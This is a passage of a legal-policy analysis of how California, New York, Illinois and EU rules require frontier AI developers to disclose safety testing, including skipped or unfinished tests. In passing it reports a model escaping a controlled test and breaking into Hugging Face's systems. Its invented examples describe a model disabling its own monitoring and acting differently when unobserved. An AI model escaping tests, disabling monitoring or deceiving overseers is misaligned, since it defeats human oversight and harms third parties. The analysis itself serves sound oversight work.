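An invented example shows how little a short report could contain. A developer's framework commits it to assess each new model for biological weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, "using methods suited to the model". Shortly before a launch, managers cancel a study with volunteers, and outside testers get one week with the model instead of the planned four. An early version scores above the company's biological threshold, but the release version scores below it after more safety training. Nobody has designed a test for whether the model deceives its overseers.

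The company then publishes one sentence for each of the four required summaries. It reports that it assessed the model for all three risks, that the results were below its thresholds, that an outside group took part in the biological testing, and that its safety committee approved the release.

| What happened | Whether the four summaries must include it |
|---|---|
| Managers cancelled the volunteer study | No, because the company did not conduct it and the framework did not promise it |
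| Outside testers got one week instead of four | Unclear. The "extent" of their involvement could include its length, but probably not the length originally planned |
| An early version scored above the threshold | Probably, if the company ran the test under its framework. It might reply that the early version was not the model it deployed |
| Nobody designed a test for deception | No, unless the framework committed the company to one |

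Leaving out the early score is the most serious of these omissions and the one the laws are most likely to apply to. The second summary covers results, with no exception for bad ones. The false-statement rules might also apply to some of these omissions if leaving out a fact makes the published sentences misleading.

The summary of third-party involvement is more useful than the others for finding gaps, because a company that used no outside evaluators would have to report that. Unlike a signatory of the EU Code, the company would not have to explain why. California's expert group had included independent evaluations among its main subjects, but the Assembly committee described the bill as adopting only some of the group's recommendations. Under the final law, developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators but do not have to use any.

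The fourth summary can also expose a gap, but only if a reader checks every promise in the framework against the report. A reader who finds a promised step missing can then ask the company about it or complain to the state. In the invented example, the reader would find nothing missing, because the company promised only to use suitable methods.

### Smaller developers

Smaller frontier developers publish a basic notice instead of the four summaries. It contains seven items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its intended uses, the kinds of output it produces, and any general restrictions on its use.

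Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A new company could raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as any on the market, and have to publish only these seven facts because it has few paying customers. The threshold uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose sales pass $500 million in the spring can keep publishing the short report until the following January.

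California's legislature knowingly accepted this gap. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it found that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. But the short report also applies to a small company whose model is at the frontier, where the reason for the exemption is much weaker. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and could propose a different threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one.

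### Confidential summaries of internal use

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or help train the next model. The Assembly committee warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, when the public has no transparency report. The expert group was particularly concerned that capable models might learn to deceive people and get around the controls meant to keep them safe.

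Large developers must send confidential summaries to a state office, normally every three months (section 22757.12(d) in California and section 1422(2) in New York). These summaries are meant to cover this period. In New York, current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

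These summaries have the same limitation as the public ones. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the New York duty as filing quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, but the act requires only a summary of any assessment the developer has made. A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter may have nothing to send. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal risks, so a long gap in filings could show that the company was not following its framework. The office would have to notice the gap and check the framework, since neither law requires a developer to report that it made no assessment.

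The public cannot make this check because both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. Both also limit access to the summaries within the office that receives them. There are good reasons to keep some of the contents secret, such as how a model got past a company's monitoring, but it is harder to see why a state should keep secret that a developer has filed nothing for a year.

New York's exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's exemption refers to section 22757.12, which contains the California duty, so New York's drafters may have adapted the reference without noticing that they had moved the duty. Someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply, but the argument would probably fail because the act requires confidential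 submission and restricted access, and no other kind of internal-use report fits the exemption's description.

### Where the two states differ

The transparency reports required by California and New York are nearly identical, but the statutes differ on several points that affect how much a developer must disclose and who sees it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* overstates the similarity by describing the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

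| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and notifies in writing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office agrees |
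| Sharing those summaries with other authorities | No express provision | The office may share them, and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Disclosure that matches industry best practice | Encouraged but not required | No equivalent provision |
| Annual state report | Anonymised information about safety incidents | The same, plus anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |
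| Further reporting rules | No general power for the Office of Emergency Services to make them | The office may make them |

The words "in detail" could matter a good deal, because the framework determines what the public can check. A company can satisfy California by describing its approach in general terms. In New York, a framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" is open to the objection that it lacks detail. Companies generally publish one framework for all their models, so they may well write it to New York's standard, which would also benefit Californians. But the phrase is undefined, so a developer could describe its committees and approval procedures at length while remaining vague about its tests.

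New York has launched a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at the public Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the center will help the state review developers' frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. Reviewers who compare several frameworks should be able to tell which ones cover testing in unusually little detail. If the center runs its own tests, they may also fill some of the gaps that developers leave.

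A sentence in section 22757.12(c) of California's law encourages developers to follow industry best practice but does not require them to. If most of the industry began to publish lists of the tests it had planned and dropped, a California developer could cite that sentence to explain why it had not done the same. New York's act has no such sentence, but that alone does not oblige a developer to match its rivals. In both states, a company becomes bound to a disclosure practice if it writes the practice into its framework.

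The schedule for internal-use summaries matters because a year is a long time between reports on a model that company staff use every day. Only New York requires companies to get the office's agreement to a slower schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to consider negotiating less frequent reports, so the office should expect such requests.

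New York's power to share the summaries could also make them more useful. A single state office may see only a few reports each quarter and may lack experts in, say, biological weapons, but it could send a summary to an agency that has them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports. California's law allows its officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but the provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so California may find it harder to exchange those.

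### New York's power to require more

Section 1429 gives the New York office its rulemaking power. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples are information about what follows a serious incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is expressly not exhaustive, so a rule on reporting what testing covered could fit.

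A short rule could require a large developer to list, for each kind of catastrophic risk, the tests it planned, the tests it finished, and the model versions it tested, with a sentence explaining each test it cancelled or stopped early. The rule would not require any particular test, so it would keep the main advantage of the states' approach. The burden would also be small, since a company that plans its testing properly already has most of this information.

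A developer could resist the rule by arguing that "may consider" is an odd way to grant a power and only lets the office think about new requirements. That reading would leave the sentence with almost no purpose, and Morrison Foerster reads the act as allowing the office to impose new requirements. A better argument is that a demanding new rule would undo the compromise the legislature made when it amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But the same amendments contain section 1429, so the legislature evidently did not want the two laws to match in every respect.

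The office might also use the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The act lets the office set the statement's form and require further information, but the listed contents concern a company's identity, ownership and contacts. Developers renew the statement every two years or when the information materially changes, so it would be poorly suited to collecting details about individual models.

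New York has so far focused on setting up the system for administering the RAISE Act. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, will administer the act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's November 2026 guide to the requirements covers registration, frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and internal-use summaries, but does not include a rule on skipped tests.

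WRFA reported in September 2026 that Hochul would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the act. If the office writes a coverage rule, it will have to decide whether developers publish the information or submit it confidentially. Publication would also help readers outside New York, because anyone could read a list of cancelled tests on a company's website.

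## Proposals for mandatory test records and outside audits

Some legislators and campaigners think no rule about summaries can expose omissions, because the developer decides what goes into a summary. They want developers to keep detailed records of their tests and let outsiders check them. California's legislature passed a bill like this in 2024, and New York's passed a weaker one in 2025, but neither is in force. Illinois has since made outside audits mandatory from 2028, and California has created a system for approving auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

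### The case for records that others can check

A reader who checks a developer's summary against its framework is comparing two documents that the same company wrote. The company also holds the records needed to discover a cancelled volunteer study, a shortened outside test or an unreported early score, namely the original schedule, the testers' contract and the scores themselves.

A duty to keep records would help most if the records had to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test. That requires the full test conditions, including the number of attempts the model got, which a summary can leave out. If a legislature makes repeatability the standard, it does not have to list these details in the law, and the standard stays useful when testing methods change.

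Like the documentation that signatories of the EU Code keep for ten years, such records would also help investigators after an incident.

In a passage quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the expert group that Governor Newsom convened in California wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary to validate the industry's claims.

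A record of completed tests does not reveal a cancelled one unless an earlier document shows that the company had planned it. The strongest proposal therefore needs a detailed testing plan, records of the tests the company ran, and an outsider who compares the two, all of which SB 1047 had.

### SB 1047 and the early drafts of SB 53

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before it began training a model. The document would have had to identify a testing procedure and state the protocol's requirements clearly enough for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed them.

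Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The developer then had to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance that described the testing that supported it.

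From 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish the audit report with limited redactions and give the attorney general the full version on request.

This audit would have checked more than whether the developer kept its promises. SB 1047 itself required a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk, so the auditor would also have had to judge whether the tests were adequate. An auditor who learned of the cancelled volunteer study could have asked whether the remaining tests still met that standard. Two auditors might have disagreed on the answer, since the bill named no tests.

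Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that it could create a "false sense of security", but this concerned the bill's focus on the largest models and had little to do with records or audits.

Early drafts of SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, also required independent audits, but opponents got that requirement removed in 2025. The final law does not require anyone to check what developers write about their own testing.

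### New York's record duty and its repeal

New York's bill at first closely resembled SB 1047. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), printed in March as S6953, required test records and a yearly independent audit. In June the legislature passed a later version, S6953-B, without the audit requirement.

The passed version did require a large developer, before deploying a frontier model, to record "information on the specific tests and test results" used in any assessment that the act or the developer's own protocol required. The record had to provide "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to make it "as and when reasonably possible" and keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

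The protocol also had to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could evade control. The legislature specified these questions but let the developer choose the tests.

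S6953-B still had weaknesses as a way of finding omissions. The records covered only tests "used in" an assessment, so a company could argue that it had not used a test it abandoned halfway or whose result it disliked. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing, but third parties had no right to see them. The attorney general and the state's emergency services division could ask for the protocol, but the act gave them no express right to the test records, so they would probably have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to get them.

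The table compares the main provisions of the three versions.

| Subject | First draft, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | Replacement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing plan | Detailed procedure, with requirements that a third party can check | Detailed procedure | Detailed description of how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds |
| Test records | Replicable, for any assessment | Replicable, for assessments that the act or the protocol requires | None |
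| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Misleading documents | Ban on knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions | The same | Ban on materially false or misleading statements |

Governor Hochul signed S6953-B in December 2025 only after reaching an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole 2025 article and enacted a new one that dropped the duty to record tests and the express ban on misleading omissions.

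The record duty may have applied for about a week. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the original text took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and the organisation's entry on the replacement dates its adoption to 27 March. Developers are unlikely to have changed their practice in that time.

The new article requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not require the developer to keep anything about a test that it never described in a document it had to publish.

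### The critique of SB 53

ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It mainly objects that nobody has to verify what developers publish. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. The law would let a company say in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI adds that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That criticism is a little unfair, because a developer must publish a justification for any material change, though the justification does not need the state's approval.

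ARI also complains that the law is hard to update, gives officials no emergency powers, and does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use.

These complaints need different remedies. An auditor with access to a company's files could tell whether it ran the tests it promised. Without a minimum standard, though, the auditor would have to pass a company that promised almost nothing and did almost nothing. ARI therefore also wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards. It praised the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed because it required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The 2026 replacement dropped both rules.

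### Illinois SB 315

Illinois enacted the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

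Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to check under Illinois's AI safety law. DLA Piper (2026) says the statute's phrase "independent audit of compliance" refers to the section on frontier AI frameworks. Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* read it the same way. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers all the act's obligations and the company's internal controls, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also reads it broadly. The narrower reading is more likely to be right because DLA Piper bases it on the statute's wording.

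The difference matters when a developer runs a test but leaves it out of its report. An auditor who checks every obligation would compare the transparency report with the company's files and could find the missing score, while one who checks only the framework might see the score and have no duty to mention it.

The two readings lead to much the same result for tests that the developer never ran. If the developer had promised the test in its framework, the auditor would find a breach. If it had promised only "methods suited to the model", the auditor would have to decide which methods were suitable, without the reasonable-care standard that SB 1047 would have supplied. A cautious auditor would probably accept the developer's explanation for not running the test.

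Illinois's audits are best understood as checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as "examining model risks and mitigations", which would come much closer to checking what testing covered, but none of the other firms describes them that way.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor's report must include recommendations, so an auditor could suggest that the developer add an obvious missing test. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days, so the public will see less than the auditor.

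Concerns from Anthropic, which would be one of the audited companies, and others shaped the final text of the Illinois bill. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says that late amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include, and how to protect proprietary information. The amendments also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

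### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. Neither has brought back the compulsory audit that SB 53 lost.

SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

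The law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that would mostly mean checking whether the developer follows its framework. However, a designated organisation must show that it can assess a model's risks and identify the right metrics and methods, so a developer could also pay one to judge whether its testing was adequate.

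SB 813 might improve coverage through its working groups, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies and will help the state identify standards. If they agreed, for example, that a serious biological risk assessment includes a study with volunteers, auditors elsewhere could judge a vague framework against that standard. The organisations must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods, though not the results of their audits.

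The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. CIO Dive describes a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an earlier version would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow industry standards, and would have prohibited conflicts of interest. These rules cover who may audit and how auditors must behave, but not which tests an auditor of a frontier model should expect to find.

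### What OpenAI asked for

In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. Earlier that summer, it had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two requests from OpenAI's post. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past a third party's security and compromising its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

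The quoted passages contain no request for test records, outside audits or explanations of skipped tests. Monitoring would show what a model did during a test, but would provide no information about a test the company had cancelled. Still, a company that watches its evaluations closely enough to notice an escape will have logs of them, and these would cover part of what S6953-B required. OpenAI could probably have supported a record-keeping rule with little extra burden.

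### Objections and replies

Opponents of record-keeping can fairly object to the work involved. Saving the questions and answers from a written test is easy, but to make a hacking exercise repeatable, a company may have to preserve a simulated network, the exact software versions and everything the model did over several days. For a study with volunteers, it would need to keep the recruitment rules, training materials and laboratory procedures. The people who run the tests would often have to document them too, so a heavy record-keeping duty could lead to fewer tests.

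Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford this work, and a company that cannot reconstruct its own test has little reason to trust the result. The cost objection is stronger against S6953-B, which applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, so a start-up with few customers could have faced the full record requirements. SB 813 tries to limit the cost of audits by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements.

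Publishing test details would also carry the same security risks as publishing the EU's confidential Model Reports. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. But SB 1047 and S6953-B required companies only to keep their test records, not to publish them. Companies had to publish only the protocol and, under SB 1047, the audit report, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets.

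Secrets could also leak from outside auditors. SB 813 deals with this partly by requiring the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend an auditor's designation. A rule could also require auditors to read the most dangerous material only on the company's premises.

The record-keeping bills listed no specific tests, so the worry that the law would freeze testing methods does not apply to them, though it is a good argument against a statute that does list tests. The more realistic danger is that audits would make testing routine. Auditors like checklists, and a company that knows an auditor will read every result may stop trying unusual tests that could embarrass it.

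If the law requires companies to record every experiment, staff may avoid quick, informal tests, which often reveal unexpected behaviour. If it covers only formal assessments, as S6953-B did, a company can call an unwelcome test informal and leave it out. One compromise would be to require a full record of formal tests and a one-line record of any other test that produced a worrying result. The company would still decide which results were worrying, but it would have to do so in writing.

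The most serious objection is that audits could give false reassurance. A statement that a developer "complied with its framework" may sound like a finding that its model is safe. In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor will want to be hired again next year. The ban on financial interests that Crowell & Moring describes does not remove that incentive. Few people understand both auditing and dangerous-capability testing, so the first audits may also concentrate on paperwork.

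Supporters can reply that a developer's unaudited summary carries the same risk of false confidence, with less evidence to support it. They can also reduce the risk by having the auditor state the audit's limits. For example, an Illinois auditor could write in the published summary that the developer had kept all its promises, but that its framework did not commit it to any tests with human volunteers.

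## Whether silence about a skipped test breaks the law

Most of these proposals are not law, and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. For now, anyone who objects to a skipped test has to rely on the wording of the three instruments. Silence usually breaks them only indirectly, when the developer has promised the test or published something that the missing test makes misleading.

### Nine planned tests

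Take an invented company that has signed the Code and earns several billion dollars a year. It is about to release a frontier model that can speak as well as write, and it sells in Europe, California and New York. Assume that New York's act already applies. The staff plan nine evaluations:

1. written questions about biological and chemical weapons;
2. written questions about nuclear and radiological weapons;
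3. attempts by outside experts to get weapons advice past the safeguards;
4. a study of whether volunteers do better at risky laboratory work with the model's help;
5. simulated break-ins to a computer network;
6. a search for unknown flaws in widely used software;
7. a check on whether the model behaves differently when it seems that nobody is watching;
8. 200 long programming jobs, to see whether the model disables its own monitoring;
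9. conversations in which the model tries to change people's political views.

The company finishes testing in seven of the nine areas. It stops the programming jobs after 100 because another team needs the computers, and the model disabled its monitoring in six of those 100. It drops the volunteer study for lack of time, although the study is the main test of biological risk in its internal plan. Nobody thought of a tenth area, misuse by voice. A fraudster might have the model make phone calls, or a user might find that it answers spoken requests it would refuse in writing.

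The company's framework promises only to "assess each catastrophic risk with methods suited to the model".

| Item | What the AI Office must receive under the Code | What the company must publish under the two state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Seven finished tests | All seven, because Measure 7.3 covers "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" | Summaries covering six, as "assessments of catastrophic risks". Changing political views is not a catastrophic risk |
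| Half-finished programming test | The results, under the same words of Measure 7.3 | Probably a summary of the results, if the company "conducted" the test under its framework |
| Dropped volunteer study | No specific report. Records of "key decisions" on request (Measure 10.1) | Nothing, because the company never "conducted" it |
| Misuse by voice | No specific report, but Measure 3.2 may have required the test | Only the fact that the model can speak, under "modalities of output" |

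The state laws require summaries of "assessments", and a company can treat its three finished weapons tests as one assessment and its two hacking tests as another. Three short entries might therefore be enough to comply, and readers of the public report might not learn that there were nine tests, or even six.

The half-finished test is the hardest to classify. The better reading is that the company assessed the model on 100 jobs and has those results to summarise, though it could argue that it never completed an assessment and so has no results. Section 5(b) of SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, supports the first reading because it requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which include transparency. New York's act has no such instruction, but the Code's recitals similarly require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing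 and reducing systemic risk.

The company would not have to report the six cases as safety incidents in either state. Both laws count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. If the model had deceived the company in the same way during ordinary work, and the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and the office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours.

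State officials might still see the results in the company's confidential summaries about internal use. The duty to submit those summaries covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, while the public report covers only assessments under the framework. If the programming jobs resemble what the company's own engineers ask the model to do, the company would find it hard to leave the test out of the summaries.

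On voice, the Code goes much further than the state laws. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", and Samwald and colleagues list handling several modalities, such as text and audio, as a possible source of risk. The company might argue that a model knows no more about weapons when it speaks than when it writes, but this argument is weak for manipulation. The Code focuses particularly on people who cannot tell that someone is influencing them, and a person on the phone may not realise that the caller is a machine. The AI Office could notice from the Model Report that every test used text.

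Under the state laws, much voice misuse is not a catastrophic risk. A scam that robs thousands of people one call at a time would probably not count as a single incident, however much it cost. Spoken requests that get past the safeguards on weapons advice would matter, but neither law requires the company to test for them. A careful reader could see that the model speaks and that no summary mentions speech. But the report does not have to list the model's inputs, only its outputs, so a model that listens but replies in writing would look like an ordinary text model.

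### If the framework promised the test

Both states require a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it is a violation whatever the developer publishes. The outcome for the dropped volunteer study depends on how the company worded its promise. It might have written any of these sentences:

- **"Before every release, we complete a laboratory study with at least 40 volunteers."** The company has plainly broken its framework.
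- **"We run volunteer studies where feasible."** The company would argue that it had no time. The state could reply that the company chose the launch date, so it caused the shortage itself.
- **"We assess each catastrophic risk with methods suited to the model."** The company ran three other weapons tests and would argue that they were suitable.

A court would find little help in SB 53 for interpreting the third sentence, the one in the invented framework. *California's Disclosure Gambit* (Stanford Law School, 2026) points out that the statute does not define an adequate assessment. SB 53 also does not forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. A court would have to look elsewhere for the meaning of "suited."

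The internal plan is the most obvious evidence. If the company's experts called the volunteer study the main test, the state could argue that they did not consider the other tests sufficient. The company would reply that a plan is not part of the framework and that staff often plan more than they need. It would probably win unless the documents showed that the experts had objected to the launch. If courts treated every internal plan as a binding promise, companies would also have a reason to stop writing plans down.

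A framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If this framework had committed the company to following them, and volunteer studies had become standard, skipping one could be a breach. But a company can describe its approach to best practices without promising to adopt any particular one.

The state could instead argue that the framework is too vague to comply. Both laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and both allow penalties against a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. A promise to use suitable methods is hardly a protocol. The argument is stronger in New York, where the framework must also be detailed. Even if the state won, the violation would be publishing an inadequate framework, and the company would still have no duty to mention the dropped study.

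### When a true sentence misleads

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 and section 1421(4) of the RAISE Act forbid a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about its compliance with its framework. Both bans cover any statement, whether in a transparency report, a blog post or an interview.

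Neither act defines "misleading", and no court has yet interpreted the word in either. Judges will probably look to older areas of law where the same problem has come up, especially securities law and consumer protection.

The leading securities case is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2024. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a type of fuel oil for which demand had fallen. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*, an investor sued because Macquarie had not disclosed how much of the storage business depended on that oil. Item 303, a disclosure rule, requires companies to report trends of this kind. The Court had to decide whether breaking Item 303 by staying silent was enough for a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements and omissions that make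 a company's other statements misleading.

The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In a pure omission, the speaker stays silent and nothing about the situation would lead anyone to read something into the silence (Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). Half-truths, in the Court's words, "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024).

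Consumer protection law reaches a similar result by considering the overall impression. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive business practices. As it restated its test in the Federal Register (2016), a "representation, omission or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and the point is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC judges this by the "net impression." A company that needs to qualify a claim must do so prominently.

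A court that borrowed these ideas might judge the invented company's possible statements as follows.

| Published sentence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We completed all the evaluations we planned." | False, because the company finished only seven of nine |
| "Our completed tests found no attempt to disable monitoring." | Probably misleading. It is literally true, but the unfinished test found six |
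| "We tested the model for biological risk." | Arguable, because the company ran some tests but dropped the main one |
| "We tested for biological risk with written questions and outside experts." | Probably not misleading |
| "We tested the model in every way that people can use it." | False, because nobody tested speech |

A dropped test matters most for the third sentence. The state would argue that readers take "tested" to mean that the company did the testing it thought necessary, and that the company left out the fact most likely to change their minds. The company would reply that the sentence is true and that every summary leaves something out. It could add that if omitting a dropped test always made a summary misleading, the ban would amount to a duty to list dropped tests, which neither legislature enacted.

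The company has the better argument if it publishes only that sentence. Its argument is much weaker if it adds a conclusion, such as "and we found that the model gives novices no meaningful help". The volunteer study was meant to test that claim, so readers would need to know that the company never ran it.

A vague framework protects a company that drops a test, but the company takes on legal risk if its summary is also vague, because readers may take a broad claim to cover the missing test. A lawyer would probably advise the company to promise as little as possible in the framework and describe precisely what it did in the summary. An expert reading that accurate summary might work out what was missing, but most readers would not.

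The case for liability is stronger for hiding a test result than for skipping a test, because readers tend to assume that a test the report doesn't mention was never run. If a report describes its biological tests one by one and mentions no volunteer study, a reader will probably infer, correctly, that there was none. If it describes its loss-of-control tests and mentions no programming jobs, the same reader will infer that the company never ran any, when in fact it did.

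The state may not need the half-truth rule to deal with a hidden result. In *Macquarie*, the Court noted that the securities regulator could still enforce Item 303 directly. Similarly, the AI laws let the state penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant report. A summary that leaves out a required assessment violates the law even if nothing else in the report is misleading. The half-truth rule matters mainly for the dropped study and the untested voice feature, which no provision requires the company to report.

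New York's drafting history helps a company that stays silent about a skipped test. The version of the RAISE Act passed in 2025, as printed by the New York State Senate, banned knowingly misleading "statements or omissions", while the replacement covers only statements. A court could conclude that the legislature decided to stop penalising omissions.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the legislature replaced the whole article with text close to California's and may have removed the word without discussing it. The new version also drops "knowingly", which makes it stricter in that respect. A half-truth is a misleading statement under either version. The change probably still rules out liability for pure silence in New York, but it should not protect a company whose published statements give a false picture.

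It is also unclear to whom a misstatement has to matter, because neither state law specifies this. The FTC asks whether a misstatement would affect consumers' decisions about a product, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer tested its ability to help with weapons. The state laws exist to inform the public and the government about catastrophic risk, so a court should ask whether the missing fact would matter to someone judging that risk.

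Both acts leave duties under other laws in place, so a system card that misled customers could also break the federal ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC explicitly applies to omissions.

### Reasonable statements in good faith

Both states exempt a statement from the ban on misleading statements if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. In California, the exception was one of several amendments that narrowed the bill, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis.

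The exception makes sense for scientific judgements. Suppose the company had run all nine tests properly, concluded that the model gave novices little help, and turned out to be wrong. Penalising it for the mistake would discourage developers from publishing conclusions. Without the volunteer study, the same conclusion is harder to defend, because the company knew it lacked its most important evidence.

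The case is harder if the person who writes the report does not know about the dropped study. A communications officer might write "we completed our biological testing" after reading the plan but not the results. The officer acted in good faith, but others at the company knew the study had been dropped. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, unless it found that publishing the sentence without asking the testing team was unreasonable.

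Courts often require the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, but neither statute settles who has the burden here. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement was unreasonable or not made in good faith. That may be true if the state has no documentary evidence, but the company would struggle to rely on the exception if the state had an email in which a manager wrote that the launch was going ahead without "the number that matters".

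The good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that breaks a specific promise in its framework cannot avoid liability by showing that it acted in good faith. Its reasons might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

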